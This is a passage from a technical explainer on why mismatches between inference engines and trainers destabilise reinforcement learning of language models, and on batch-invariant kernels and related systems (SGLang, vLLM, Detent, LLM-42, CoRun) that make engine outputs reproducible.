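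The same vector appears in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate text from a fixed source. The loss is $-\sum_v q_v \log p_v$, where $q$ is the source's distribution, and $\bar s$ is the direction that reduces it fastest. Drift therefore moves the trainer's distribution toward the engine's, as fine-tuning on the engine's text would, with a strength equal to the mean reward.

### An example with two tokens

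Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and receives a reward of 1 either way. The trainer gives the first token a probability of 0.50. The engine's log-odds for that token (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other token's) are always 0.08 higher than the trainer's, so the engine gives it a probability of 0.52. Because the reward is constant, its covariance with anything is zero, and the update consists entirely of drift.

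With a step size of 1 on the two logits, the average update raises the first logit by 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02 and lowers the other by the same amount. The trainer's log-odds rise by 0.04, and its probability becomes 0.51. When the engine loads the new weights, its probability rises to 0.53. After another update, the trainer reaches 0.52, the engine's starting probability, but the engine is now at 0.54.

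| Updates | Trainer | Engine | Trainer, if the engine stayed at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.515 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

After 50 updates, the trainer gives one of two equally good tokens a much higher probability than the other, although the gap between the programs never exceeds 0.02. If the engine keeps its original weights (last column), the trainer closes half of the remaining gap with each update and stops at 0.52.

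Real learning rates are far smaller, so the same movement would take much longer. The example also assumes that the engine's error always has the same sign. If its log-odds were 0.08 too high at one step and 0.08 too low at the next, the effects would mostly cancel. Low-precision engines are a plausible source of persistent errors, because a weight rounded to FP8 keeps the same rounded value until training has moved it a long way. It is less clear that errors from differences in reduction order keep their sign as the weights change.

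### Why imitating another model is safe

Developers routinely train models on text that a different model wrote. This works without any correction, even though the two models disagree far more than an engine and a trainer do. Marek and Ryabinin explain this with the last column of the example. The trainer's target stays fixed when the text comes from a fixed source, but it changes after every step when the engine reloads the trainer's weights.

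One experiment tested this idea by training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. A small offset added to the engine's weights created a controlled mismatch. The experiment compared three reward schemes: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and rewards centered within each group. When the engine never received new weights, only the 1/0 scheme was stable. When it received them throughout training, 1/0 was the least stable scheme and centering the most stable. The drift explanation predicts this reversal. The failures with negative rewards when the engine was never updated probably have a different cause. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it for an unwanted token indefinitely.

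In related runs with Qwen3-0.6B, training collapsed sooner with a larger offset. One method failed at about step 160 with the smallest offset, 80 with the middle one and 20 with the largest. Marek and Ryabinin use this pattern to reconcile two conflicting reports. Qiu and colleagues trained stably with an FP8 engine and only a simple correction, while runs by Microsoft's AI team diverged even with a BF16 engine and an effort to limit the mismatch. If drift accumulates, a mild mismatch takes more steps to destabilize training. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any stable run might have ended too early. Better evidence for the theory is that subtracting the mean score from the update, which Marek and Ryabinin call score centering, stabilized runs that otherwise collapsed.

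### Why centering the rewards does not remove it

In the two-token example, subtracting the group's average reward would solve the problem, because every advantage would be zero. This does not work in general, because drift arises separately at each prefix and the average advantage at a given prefix is usually not zero.

Suppose the model solves a problem half the time. After a good first step it succeeds in 90% of its attempts, and after a mistake in 10%. In a large group, the average advantage is then +0.4 after the good step and −0.4 after the mistake. Suppose also that the next word can be "so" or "thus", and that the choice doesn't affect the result. Drift still moves the trainer's relative probabilities for these two words toward the engine's after the good step and away from them after the mistake.

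The drift continues in either direction because the engine's probabilities move with the trainer's. With the same log-odds gap of 0.08, an average advantage that stayed at +0.4 would take the probability of "so" from 0.50 to about 0.68 in 50 updates, and −0.4 would take it to about 0.32. Centering makes the drift weaker than with 1/0 rewards, which fits the Countdown result. Removing the drift would require subtracting the expected reward at each prefix. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to estimate this expected reward, but GRPO has no critic.

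### How the gap grows with the length of an answer

Tiny gaps add up over a long answer. If the gap averages 0.001 nats per token, the two programs' probabilities for an 8,000-token answer differ by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000. That per-token average is realistic, since it lies between the averages that Ma and colleagues measured for a dense model and an MoE. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) gives an example with a mismatch ratio of 1.1 at every token, which multiplies to about 2.6 after 10 tokens and 13,800 after 100.

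The engine's own sampling gives the total a preferred direction. An engine draws a token more often when it overrates it, so its log-probabilities for sampled tokens are on average higher than the trainer's. The average difference is the KL divergence, which is never negative. For a typical answer of 8,000 tokens, the sequence weight

$$W(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(y_t\mid h_t)}{q(y_t\mid h_t)}$$

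is therefore around 1/3,000. Yet the average of $W$ over the engine's answers is exactly 1, because $\sum_y q(y)\,p(y)/q(y) = \sum_y p(y) = 1$. A few rare answers must have enormous weights. If the logarithm of $W$ is roughly normally distributed, half of the total weight comes from answers that the engine writes about once in 30,000 attempts. A batch of 1,024 rollouts will usually contain none of them.

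A trainer that ignores $W$ computes an update for the wrong distribution. One that multiplies each rollout by $W$ has the right update on average, but a few rollouts dominate it. Li and Liu (2025) analyze these two failures, bias and variance, with a standard inequality for gradient ascent. Let $J$ be the average reward, $g$ its true gradient, $\hat g$ the estimate that the trainer uses and $\eta$ the learning rate. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement in the weights, then

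$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta+\eta \hat g)\big] - J(\theta) \;\ge\; \eta\; g\cdot\mathbb{E}[\hat g] \;-\; \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 .$$

Bias, of which drift is one form, affects $g\cdot\mathbb{E}[\hat g]$. If the estimate points away from the true gradient on average, small steps make the model worse, and collecting more rollouts does not help. Variance increases $\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2$. It does not change the estimate's average direction, but it forces the learning rate down until training hardly progresses.

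Li and Liu measure bias by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and variance by the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is the variance of the ratio $p/q$ over tokens sampled from the engine. These measures can differ greatly. If the engine gives a token a probability of one in a million, the trainer gives it one in a thousand, and the two programs otherwise nearly agree, the total variation distance is only about 0.001, but the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 1.

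In a second post, Li and Liu (2025) show that multiplying by the full sequence weight removes the bias, because the $q(y)$ in the denominator cancels the engine's sampling probability. But the variance can then grow as $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $\chi^2$ is the largest divergence at any single token. A KL divergence of 0.001 corresponds to a $\chi^2$ of roughly 0.002, so for 8,000 tokens the factor is $1.002^{8000}$, or nearly nine million. Reweighting each token by its own ratio avoids this exponential growth but leaves a bias that can grow with $T^2$, because it doesn't correct for the engine having sampled the prefix too.

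### What the mathematical bounds say

The square of the length also appears in older guarantees for reinforcement learning. Trust-region methods use rollouts from one policy to estimate how much another would improve the reward. If the estimated improvement exceeds the estimate's largest possible error, the reward must rise. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out how this error depends on length.

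Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between the two programs' next-token distributions after any prefix. Choosing a single token with the trainer's probabilities instead of the engine's changes the expected reward by at most $2D$. By position $t$, the programs have had $t-1$ chances to diverge, so their distributions over prefixes differ by at most $(t-1)D$. Combining the two limits and adding up all positions gives

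$$|\text{error}| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} 4D^2 (t-1) \;=\; 2T(T-1)D^2 .$$

If answers are 4,096 tokens long and the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 at every token, the limit is 1,677. A reward between 0 and 1 can't improve by that much, so the guarantee is useless.

The paper derives tighter limits that grow with $T^{3/2}$ or $T$. For the same example, the best of them is 8.2, or 4.1 with more information about the total variation distances. Both are far below 1,677, and the abstract describes the resulting guarantees as "non-vacuous", but even 4.1 is more than any possible gain in reward. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes a total KL divergence of 0.01 nats over the answer, while the average that Ma and colleagues measured for a dense model would add up to about 2.6 nats.

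These limits depend on the largest gap after any prefix the engine could produce, which no sample of rollouts can establish. A small average gap doesn't rule out a large maximum, because a very large gap at a very rare prefix hardly changes the average. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a different bound that does use an average, and describes it as tighter for long answers than its counterpart based on the maximum.

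All these results are upper limits. They explain why the classical guarantee disappears as answers get longer, but not why some runs collapse. Many runs with long answers succeed without any guarantee.

### Improbable tokens, tools and hardware

In *When Speed Kills Stability*, the ByteDance post about their four failed runs, Liu and colleagues look for the damage in particular tokens. According to *LLM-RL Training Stability*, Qi Lu's summary of this and related work, the mismatch is worst when the engine samples a token to which it gave a near-zero probability. The trainer may give that token a probability orders of magnitude lower. If the engine's probability is 1 in 10,000 and the trainer's is 1 in a million, the log-probabilities differ by 4.6 nats.

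Low-probability tokens, whose probabilities are the least reliable, also have a strong effect on the weights. When an update makes a token more likely, the gradient on its logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This factor is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and almost 1 for a token with probability 0.0001.

Ratios can amplify these pushes further. PPO's clipping leaves the ratio unlimited when a token in a wrong answer has become more likely, so that training can correct it. Li, Liu and colleagues point out in *Trust Region Masking* that numerical errors can produce the same pattern. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the engine gave it 0.001, a ratio computed from the engine's number is 900, and the token counts 900 times as much as usual. (The paper's own example has the two probabilities the wrong way round, which would give 1/900.)

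Liu and colleagues think the failed runs were fragile partly because they used tools over several turns. The output of a search engine or a code interpreter does not resemble the model's own writing, so after reading it the model is less certain and produces improbable tokens more often. These tokens have larger mismatches, which lead to large, poorly directed gradients. The resulting damage can make the model produce even more improbable tokens, which the post describes as a vicious cycle.

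The most direct evidence comes from changing the hardware. Lu reports that a run that collapsed on L20 GPUs could become stable immediately when resumed from a checkpoint on H20s, which have a smaller mismatch. The weights, data and algorithm were the same. Restarting can itself change the course of a run, so this comparison is convincing only if a restart on L20s fails again.

The largest gaps may have a cause other than ordinary rounding. To change a rare token's probability tenfold, an error must shift its logit by 2.3 relative to the others, which is much more than BF16 rounding usually does. Lu notes that turning off cascade attention, a vLLM optimization for requests that share a prefix, greatly reduced the mismatch on A100s, which suggests a problem in one kernel. Teams with a different engine version might never see it.

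Tool use can also destabilize training without any numerical mismatch. Microsoft (2026) found that the reference policy, a fixed copy of the model that some algorithms use to restrain training, often assigns much lower probability to text that follows a tool call. This increases the variance of the updates, and averages of reward, randomness or KL divergence may not reveal this increase.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) offers a rival explanation for the collapse of tool-using models. In this account, GRPO gradually lowers the likelihood of the model's answers. As the model becomes less confident, its gradients grow, which makes the likelihood fall faster. The paper's experiments on a question-answering task with search showed three phases: stagnation, steady decline and accelerated collapse. A penalty applied only when an answer's likelihood falls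 kept the gradients from exploding.

The paper also objects that the mismatch theory does not explain why PPO is more robust than GRPO on these tasks. Both algorithms can run on the same engine and trainer. The drift derivation suggests an answer. PPO's critic estimates the expected reward at each prefix, and Marek and Ryabinin note that subtracting the exact expected reward would cancel drift on average. An accurate critic should therefore protect PPO even if the mismatch is the same. Nobody has yet tested this explanation.

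*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* traces some failures to sudden jumps in the probability of control tokens, which mark the parts of a tool call. The model could still use the tools, but it no longer produced the right format. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning made training much more stable, though the model did somewhat worse on unfamiliar formats and content. The mismatch may still contribute to such failures, but together these findings make a collapse during tool use weak evidence for it.

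### Does the deployed model improve when the trainer does?

So far the question has been whether the mismatch spoils the trainer's updates. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that a good update for the trainer can still be a bad one for the engine, and the engine's policy is the one that users receive. They split the change in the engine's average reward at update $k$ into three parts:

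$$J(q_{k+1}) - J(q_k) = \underbrace{J(q_{k+1}) - J(p_{k+1})}_{\text{gap after the update}} + \underbrace{J(p_{k+1}) - J(p_k)}_{\text{trainer's improvement}} + \underbrace{J(p_k) - J(q_k)}_{\text{gap before the update}} .$$

Suppose the engine solves 50% of problems and the trainer's policy would solve 51%. After an update, the trainer's policy would solve 53%, a gain of two points, but the engine solves only 49%, a loss of one.

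Their method, MIPU, first computes an update with a capped correction for the mismatch. It then loads the new weights into the engine, uses the engine to answer a set of validation problems, and compares the two programs' average log-probabilities for each answer. If the trainer assigns noticeably higher probabilities to the correct answers than the engine does, or noticeably lower ones to the wrong answers, the improvement may not have carried over to the engine, so MIPU restores the previous weights.

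Liang and colleagues tested this with FP8 engines on five mathematics benchmarks. With MIPU, Qwen3-4B averaged 66.7%, compared with 64.4% for plain GRPO, and Qwen3-1.7B averaged 54.0%, compared with 50.9%. Only the MIPU runs remained stable to the end. On Qwen3-4B, the correction without the acceptance test reached 65.4%. The acceptance test without the correction prevented a collapse but reached only 62.8%, because there were few good updates to accept.

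A control experiment tested whether rejecting updates helps only by slowing training. A run that rejected 67.0% of updates at random still collapsed, while one that used the acceptance test and rejected 53.5% did not. The test therefore detects something harmful in the updates it rejects. However, it uses a rough proxy for the difference in reward, so it does not directly show that the trainer's policy was improving while the engine's was not. The method also has no formal guarantee of improvement.

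Over a whole run, most of the gaps in the decomposition cancel, because the gap after one update appears again, with the opposite sign, as the gap before the next. Only the gaps at the beginning and end remain. If the engine's reward collapses, either the trainer's policy has collapsed too or the final gap is as large as the fall. A gap that large seems unlikely in BF16, given how little the averaged accuracy varied between hardware configurations in the tests by Yuan and colleagues. Gaps that small can hide the effect of a single update, but they cannot by themselves make a good model useless.

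Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, also take the deployed policy as the one to improve, but they make agreement between the programs part of the training objective. They subtract a penalty from each token's advantage:

$$A'_t = A_t - \lambda\,|p_t - q_t| ,$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the trainer's and engine's probabilities for the sampled token at the same weights. The penalty does not change the arithmetic of either program. It makes tokens on which they disagree less attractive, so the model learns to write text on which they agree.

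A permanent penalty prevented collapse in their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it slowed early learning and lowered the final score. They concluded that training tolerates some mismatch and that reducing it further wastes effort. In the final method, $\lambda$ rises when the average difference in probability is above a threshold and falls when the difference is below that threshold. The threshold was 0.0037 for Qwen3-8B and 0.0050 for the MoE Qwen3-30B-A3B.

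The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Model and engine format | GRPO | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BF16 | 67.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, FP8 | 64.7 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, BF16 | 69.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, FP8 | 65.2 | 67.7 |

The gain is consistent in direction but uncertain in size. With other settings of the method, Qwen3-8B in BF16 averaged between 68.6 and 70.7, and the chosen setting was the best on the same benchmarks reported in the table. Much of its advantage came from the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, where it scored 52.5 and the other settings scored between 43.6 and 49.5.

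### Where the explanations agree and where they compete

All of these accounts involve a feedback loop in which the engine generates the training data, the data change the weights, and the engine generates more data with the new weights. A mismatch that would be harmless in a single pass can therefore do damage over hundreds of updates. In all of them, the average size of the mismatch is also a poor guide to the danger. For drift, the mismatch's direction and persistence matter most. In the ByteDance diagnosis, a few extreme tokens matter more than the rest.

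The accounts make different predictions on this last point. If improbable tokens are the main cause, removing or restraining them should be enough. But drift can also build up from small errors on ordinary tokens, as in the two-token example, where neither probability is close to zero. Liu, Liu and colleagues used a penalty that is very small for rare tokens, only about 0.0001 when the two probabilities are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. They also tried a penalty on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is much larger for such gaps, and it performed worse. This result fits drift better, though the ratio penalty may have performed worse because it discouraged useful exploration.

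The same researchers found training more stable at a sampling temperature of 1.0 than at 0.3. The programs divide the logits by the temperature, so a temperature of 0.3 more than triples any error in them. It also makes improbable tokens rarer, which should help if those tokens cause the trouble. The larger errors could outweigh that benefit, so the result is compatible with both explanations.

Gradient noise may also contribute. In the runs reported in *Beyond Precision*, it grew along with the mismatch, which the paper attributes partly to the optimization. Lowering the learning rate over time stabilized the runs, but this does not show which explanation is correct, because a smaller learning rate also slows drift and weakens the effect of any extreme token.

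Researchers could test Liang and colleagues' objection more directly by generating answers with the trainer's policy during a collapse. If those answers were still good, the fault would lie in the step from trainer to engine. If they were bad too, the updates must have damaged the weights. To find out whether the mismatch causes that damage, researchers have to remove the mismatch and leave everything else in the run unchanged.

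## How can an engine give the same result at any batch size?

Removing the mismatch begins with the engine, because a trainer cannot match probabilities that change with the engine's workload. The usual method is to replace every kernel whose reduction order depends on the batch size with a batch-invariant one. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, define the property for a kernel $F_n$ that processes a batch $X$ of $n$ requests. It is batch-invariant if

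$$x_i = x'_j \;\Rightarrow\; F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j$$

for all batch sizes $n$ and $m$ and all positions $i$ and $j$. In words, a request gets the same result in any batch and at any place in it. The reduction order may still depend on the request itself, for instance on its length.

Most operations in a language model treat each number separately, so the batch size doesn't affect them. Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite only the three that add many numbers together: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

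### RMSNorm and matrix multiplication

Inside the model, a list of $d$ numbers represents each token. RMSNorm rescales this list to keep its values in a reasonable range:

$$y_i = \frac{w_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}},$$

where the $w_i$ are learned weights. When the batch contains many tokens, a fast kernel gives each token's list to one core, which adds up the squares from start to finish. When it contains only a few, most cores would have nothing to do, so the kernel splits each list among several cores and combines their partial sums. For four terms, one core computes $((a+b)+c)+d$, while two cores compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$.

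The invariant kernel always gives a whole list to one core. This leaves part of the GPU idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly. A kernel could instead split every list the same way at every batch size. That would keep more cores busy in small batches, but it would add unnecessary work in large ones.

For matrix multiplication, the invariant kernel uses one tile size and one matrix instruction for every batch, and it never divides a sum among cores as split-K kernels do. Splitting helps most when both dimensions of the output matrix are small. In a language model, one of them is usually the model's width, which is large, so there are often enough tiles to keep the cores busy without splitting. The lab's kernel was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library, and the slowdown was worst at very small batch sizes.

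Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a larger slowdown with the same kernels. On one of the matrix multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B, cuBLAS peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the invariant kernel at 194, or 63% less. They attribute the gap partly to the missing split-K and partly to newer GPU features that the invariant kernel does not use. Only the missing split-K results from invariance, since a better kernel could use the new features and still add in a fixed order.

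### Why attention is the hardest

For each token $t$, attention computes a weighted average of vectors stored for the tokens up to that point:

$$o_t = \sum_{j\le t} a_{tj}\,v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is the vector for token $j$ and $a_{tj}$ is its weight. RMSNorm always adds up the same number of terms, but this sum gets longer with every token. The engine may also process the same text in different portions. It can compute the 1,000th token alone, with the other 999 already in the KV cache, or all 1,000 at once with an empty cache. The additions for that token have to happen in the same order in both cases.

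Some attention kernels sum over cached and new tokens separately, which is why the engine in the earlier example needed five blocks where the trainer needed four. Thinking Machines Lab avoided this by storing the new tokens in the cache before the attention kernel starts, so all tokens form one sequence with one set of block boundaries.

The other difficulty is that attention often needs to split its sums. Without splitting, a single long answer could occupy a few cores while the rest of the GPU is idle. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that training steps for agents often end this way, with a few long requests still running.

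The lab split the cache into pieces of a fixed size, because with a fixed number of pieces the breaks between them can move when the engine processes more tokens together. With four pieces, for example, each covers 250 tokens if the engine processes token 1,000 alone. If it processes tokens 1,000 to 1,200 together, each covers 300, and the sum for token 1,000 breaks at different points. With 256 tokens in each piece, the breaks come after tokens 256, 512 and 768 in both cases, and the last piece of the sum for token 1,000 has 232 tokens. A longer text has more pieces, but the existing breaks stay where they are.

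### What SGLang added

Within two weeks of the lab's post, LMSYS had built these kernels into SGLang. The SGLang team also had to adapt several features of a production engine that can break batch invariance.

Chunked prefill can make an engine's output for a prompt depend on the other prompts in the batch. Prefill is the pass in which the engine reads a prompt before it starts to answer, and many engines cut long prompts into chunks. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive, the chunk limit is 8,192 tokens and the attention kernel works in pieces of 2,048. By default, SGLang fills the first chunk with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. This cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second piece, at a point that depends on the first prompt's length. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of 2,048, so it puts 2,048 tokens of the second prompt in the first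 chunk and leaves the rest for the next.

Prefix caching has a similar effect. If two requests start with the same text, the engine computes that part once and reuses it, so the second request has fewer new tokens. A kernel that passes the 1,000-token test above can handle this, but SGLang's deterministic mode at first supported prefix caching with only one of its three attention libraries, FlashAttention 3. The example for Huawei's Ascend chips in vLLM's *Batch Invariance* turns off both prefix caching and chunked prefill.

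CUDA graphs recover much of the lost speed without changing any sums. The engine records a sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single command, which avoids the delay of launching each kernel separately. With the FlashInfer attention library, CUDA graphs raised SGLang's deterministic throughput from 442 to 1,246 tokens per second.

Sampling needs its own fix. PyTorch's standard function for drawing random tokens can give a request a different draw when the batch changes, even if its probabilities stay the same. SGLang instead gives each request a seed and uses a hash function to turn the seed into a random number $u_v$ between 0 and 1 for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. At temperature 1, it then picks the token with the largest value of

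$$z_v - \log(-\log u_v),$$

where $z_v$ is the logit. The added term is called Gumbel noise, and it makes the chance of picking each token exactly equal to its softmax probability. The same logits and seed always give the same token.

LMSYS tested Qwen3-8B by repeating requests 50 times in varying batches. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same request, while the deterministic mode always produced one. In a case this test did not cover, Xin and colleagues later found that SGLang's seeded rollouts still changed when another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling. The rollouts stayed the same when all requests used only temperature sampling, the normal case in training.

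The deterministic mode increased the time to complete 256 requests by the following amounts:

| Attention library | 1,024 tokens in and out | 4,096 in and out | 8,192 in and out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 42.6% | 46.0% | 24.4% |
| FlashAttention 3 | 27.2% | 30.2% | 35.7% |
| Triton | 55.1% | 44.6% | 44.8% |

The average slowdown for the first two libraries is 34.35%. LMSYS contrasts this with a 61.5% slowdown in the lab's version, but the lab measured 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each, so the two figures come from different workloads.

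### Two identical training runs

LMSYS and the developers of slime then trained Qwen3-8B twice with GRPO and got two identical curves. Deterministic rollouts alone had made only the first iterations match, so the team also had to make the trainer deterministic to repeat the whole run. They replaced FlashAttention 3 with version 2, which can compute gradients deterministically, turned on the deterministic modes of Megatron and PyTorch, and made the GPUs always combine their results by the same method.

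verl's documentation shows how much else can differ between two runs. When verl uses several copies of the engine, each copy has its own seed, so a request can get a different answer if it goes to a different copy. Its deterministic mode therefore also fixes the routing and the order of requests. If a second language model computes the rewards, that model has to process one request at a time. Rollouts that use tools over several turns remain unrepeatable in verl, because the tools take a different amount of time in each run and the requests then reach the engine in a different order.

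Repeatability is most useful for debugging. Engineers can repeat a run up to the step where a failure begins and inspect it, or check whether a supposedly harmless code change alters the result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on the model, gives spikes in the training loss as an example of a problem that is easier to trace this way. To make the gradient of attention repeatable, DeepSeek's kernels give each core its own buffer and add the buffers in a fixed order, instead of using atomic adds.

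A batch-invariant engine also makes it easier to compare methods. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on normal SGLang, changed only the load, and got different final answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points, so this matters mainly for small differences between methods. In training, two methods produce different rollouts soon after their first different update, and one may still win because of a lucky seed, so researchers need several seeds even if every run is exactly repeatable.

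Batch-invariant results are also useful for auditing, because someone with the same model, software and hardware can rerun a request and check that the provider's output matches bit for bit. If results depended on the server's load, an auditor would need a statistical test to tell a rounding difference from a substituted model.

### What it costs, and how that changed in 2026

In the first Thinking Machines version, vLLM took 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B, compared with 26 in its normal mode. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42. The November 2025 run in which vLLM and PyTorch's training library TorchTitan matched bit for bit was 2.4 times slower than its non-matching counterpart. That prototype did not use compilation, which merges operations and removes overhead. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (May 2026) reported that compilation and CUDA graphs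 had cut the generator's time from 262 seconds to 5.4. Much of the slowness of such prototypes therefore comes from missing optimizations rather than from fixing the order of additions.

vLLM's own batch-invariant mode was still slow in mid-2026. Zhao and colleagues measured one generation step for 32 requests in version 0.25.0 and found that the mode increased it from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds, mostly because of matrix multiplication. On three large mixture-of-experts models, it reduced throughput by as much as 74%. The mode has become more widely usable, however. An earlier version of vLLM's documentation required an NVIDIA GPU of the H100 generation or newer. The later version adds older NVIDIA GPUs as well as AMD and Intel hardware, and lists several mixture-of-experts models among those tested, though it still describes the feature as beta.

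DeepSeek wrote faster kernels for DeepSeek-V4, including two for attention. The first gives each request's whole cache to one core, which works well as long as the requests fill the GPU. But with 100 cores and 110 requests, the last ten requests would leave 90 cores idle. The second kernel spreads each of these leftover requests over several cores, which exchange data through shared memory and add it up in the same order as the first kernel. DeepSeek calls the remaining overhead negligible but gives no figure.

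For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and dropped split-K in most cases. DeepSeek reports that its kernels match or beat standard split-K in most major scenarios. Some outside support comes from Xin and colleagues, who put DeepGEMM and their own kernels for combining results across GPUs into an otherwise normal engine. GPU time per token rose by only 0.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.8% for Llama-3.1-70B.

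If invariant kernels can be this fast, most of the slowdown in the deterministic modes must have another cause. Xin and colleagues argue that these modes restrict kernel choice more than necessary. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the engine uses the batch to choose among them and set their parameters. SGLang and vLLM remove the choice by keeping one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the values through which the batch influences the choice. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, only three of the selection code's 26 outputs depend on the batch. Detent finds these by analyzing the code, then looks for the fastest fixed values for the expected traffic.

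With four GPUs, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal engines, while those engines' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The highest figures come from overloaded runs, in which requests arrived faster than the slower engine could process them. In two comparisons at loads that each system could sustain, the deterministic modes took at least twice as long as Detent. For seeded rollouts, Detent reached 84 to 92% of normal throughput. Its speed depends on predictable traffic, and it took up to 4.17 times as long with values tuned for a different kind of workload.

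These figures are for the engine alone. The slowdown over a whole training step is smaller, because the engine accounts for only part of the time. Jiang's system, which also makes the trainer match the engine, increased generation time by 31%, training time by 19% and the time for the whole step by 25%.

### Repairing tokens or fixing the batch

Writing an invariant version of every kernel takes a lot of work, and Gond and colleagues complain that developers then have to maintain a second set of kernels just for determinism. *LLM-42* leaves nearly all the fast kernels in place and checks their output afterwards:

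1. The engine generates a few dozen tokens in the normal way, in whatever batch it has.
2. It processes those tokens again in a batch of fixed shape. Most kernels add in the same order whenever the shape is the same, so this second pass is repeatable.
3. It accepts the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the next token from the second pass, discards the rest and continues from there.
4. It replaces the cache entries from the first pass with those from the second. Otherwise small errors in the cache could change later tokens, even if all the tokens so far agreed.

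Checking is efficient because the engine can process many known tokens in parallel. Disagreements are also rare. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, the output usually stayed the same for hundreds of tokens before it first diverged. The engine has to redo everything after a disagreement, so longer stretches between checks waste more work. The share of tokens recomputed rose from 6.8% when checking every 32 tokens to 46.4% when checking every 256. *LLM-42* therefore uses short stretches and checks several requests together.

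The method works best when few requests need determinism. In one test with eleven requests, only one of which needed it, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them and cut total throughput from 931 to 415 tokens per second, compared with 911 for *LLM-42*. In reinforcement learning, though, every rollout needs determinism. Gond and colleagues found that *LLM-42* was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one offline workload when every request was deterministic. That mode has since improved, running 1.76 times as fast in the newer SGLang that Xin and colleagues used. There, *LLM-42* had about four to five times Detent's median latency when every request was deterministic. A trainer would also have to use the log-probabilities from the second pass, because those from the first still depend on the batch.

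*CoRun* fixes the shape of the batch in advance, so it doesn't have to repair results afterwards. It processes each prompt separately, then generates in batches of exactly 256 requests, filling empty places with dummy tokens. For most kernels, moving a request to another place in a batch of the same shape doesn't change the result, and *CoRun* replaces or restricts the few exceptions. The generation step that took 88.4 milliseconds with vLLM's invariant kernels took 32.6 with *CoRun*, and throughput rose by 15 to 324%. Gains were smallest when only a few long answers were still running and most of the batch was padding. With a single active request, *CoRun* was slower than the invariant kernels once it padded the batch to more than 64. Many rounds of rollouts end with a few long answers still running, so the average gain may overstate the benefit for training.

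### What batch invariance leaves out

Zhao and colleagues limit their guarantee to a single hardware type, software version, number format and way of splitting the model across GPUs. Batch-invariant kernels have the same limits, and switching kernel libraries can also change their results.

FP8 can also make a request's result depend on the other requests in its batch, even if the reduction order stays the same. Before rounding to 8 bits, an engine scales the numbers to fit the format's range. If it bases one scale on the largest value in the whole batch, a large value in one request changes how the numbers in all the other requests are rounded. Xin and colleagues note that a batch-invariant FP8 engine needs fixed scales or a separate scale for each token.

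Batch invariance alone also doesn't make the engine's results match the trainer's. Xin and colleagues combined SGLang's deterministic mode with a trainer that also used batch-invariant operations, and trained Llama-3.1-8B for 100 steps. Depending on the step, only 9.9 to 63.9% of tokens had bitwise identical log-probabilities in the two programs, compared with 1.0 to 47.7% for the normal versions. The two programs used different fixed reduction orders.

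The same kernels can give different results if the two programs divide the model differently. Jiang explains that, with batch-invariant kernels, it is harmless to send different requests to different GPUs or to place whole layers on different GPUs. Splitting the set of experts or a long text across GPUs can change the result, just as splitting a weight matrix does. SGLang's first deterministic mode worked with one or two GPUs, where the order of addition cannot matter because $a+b=b+a$, but not with more. vLLM now fixes the order in which GPUs add their partial sums. This makes results repeatable on four GPUs or on eight, but the results can still differ between the two. Zhang and colleagues had to redesign the sums to get the same result on both.

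## How can an engine give the same result on any number of GPUs?

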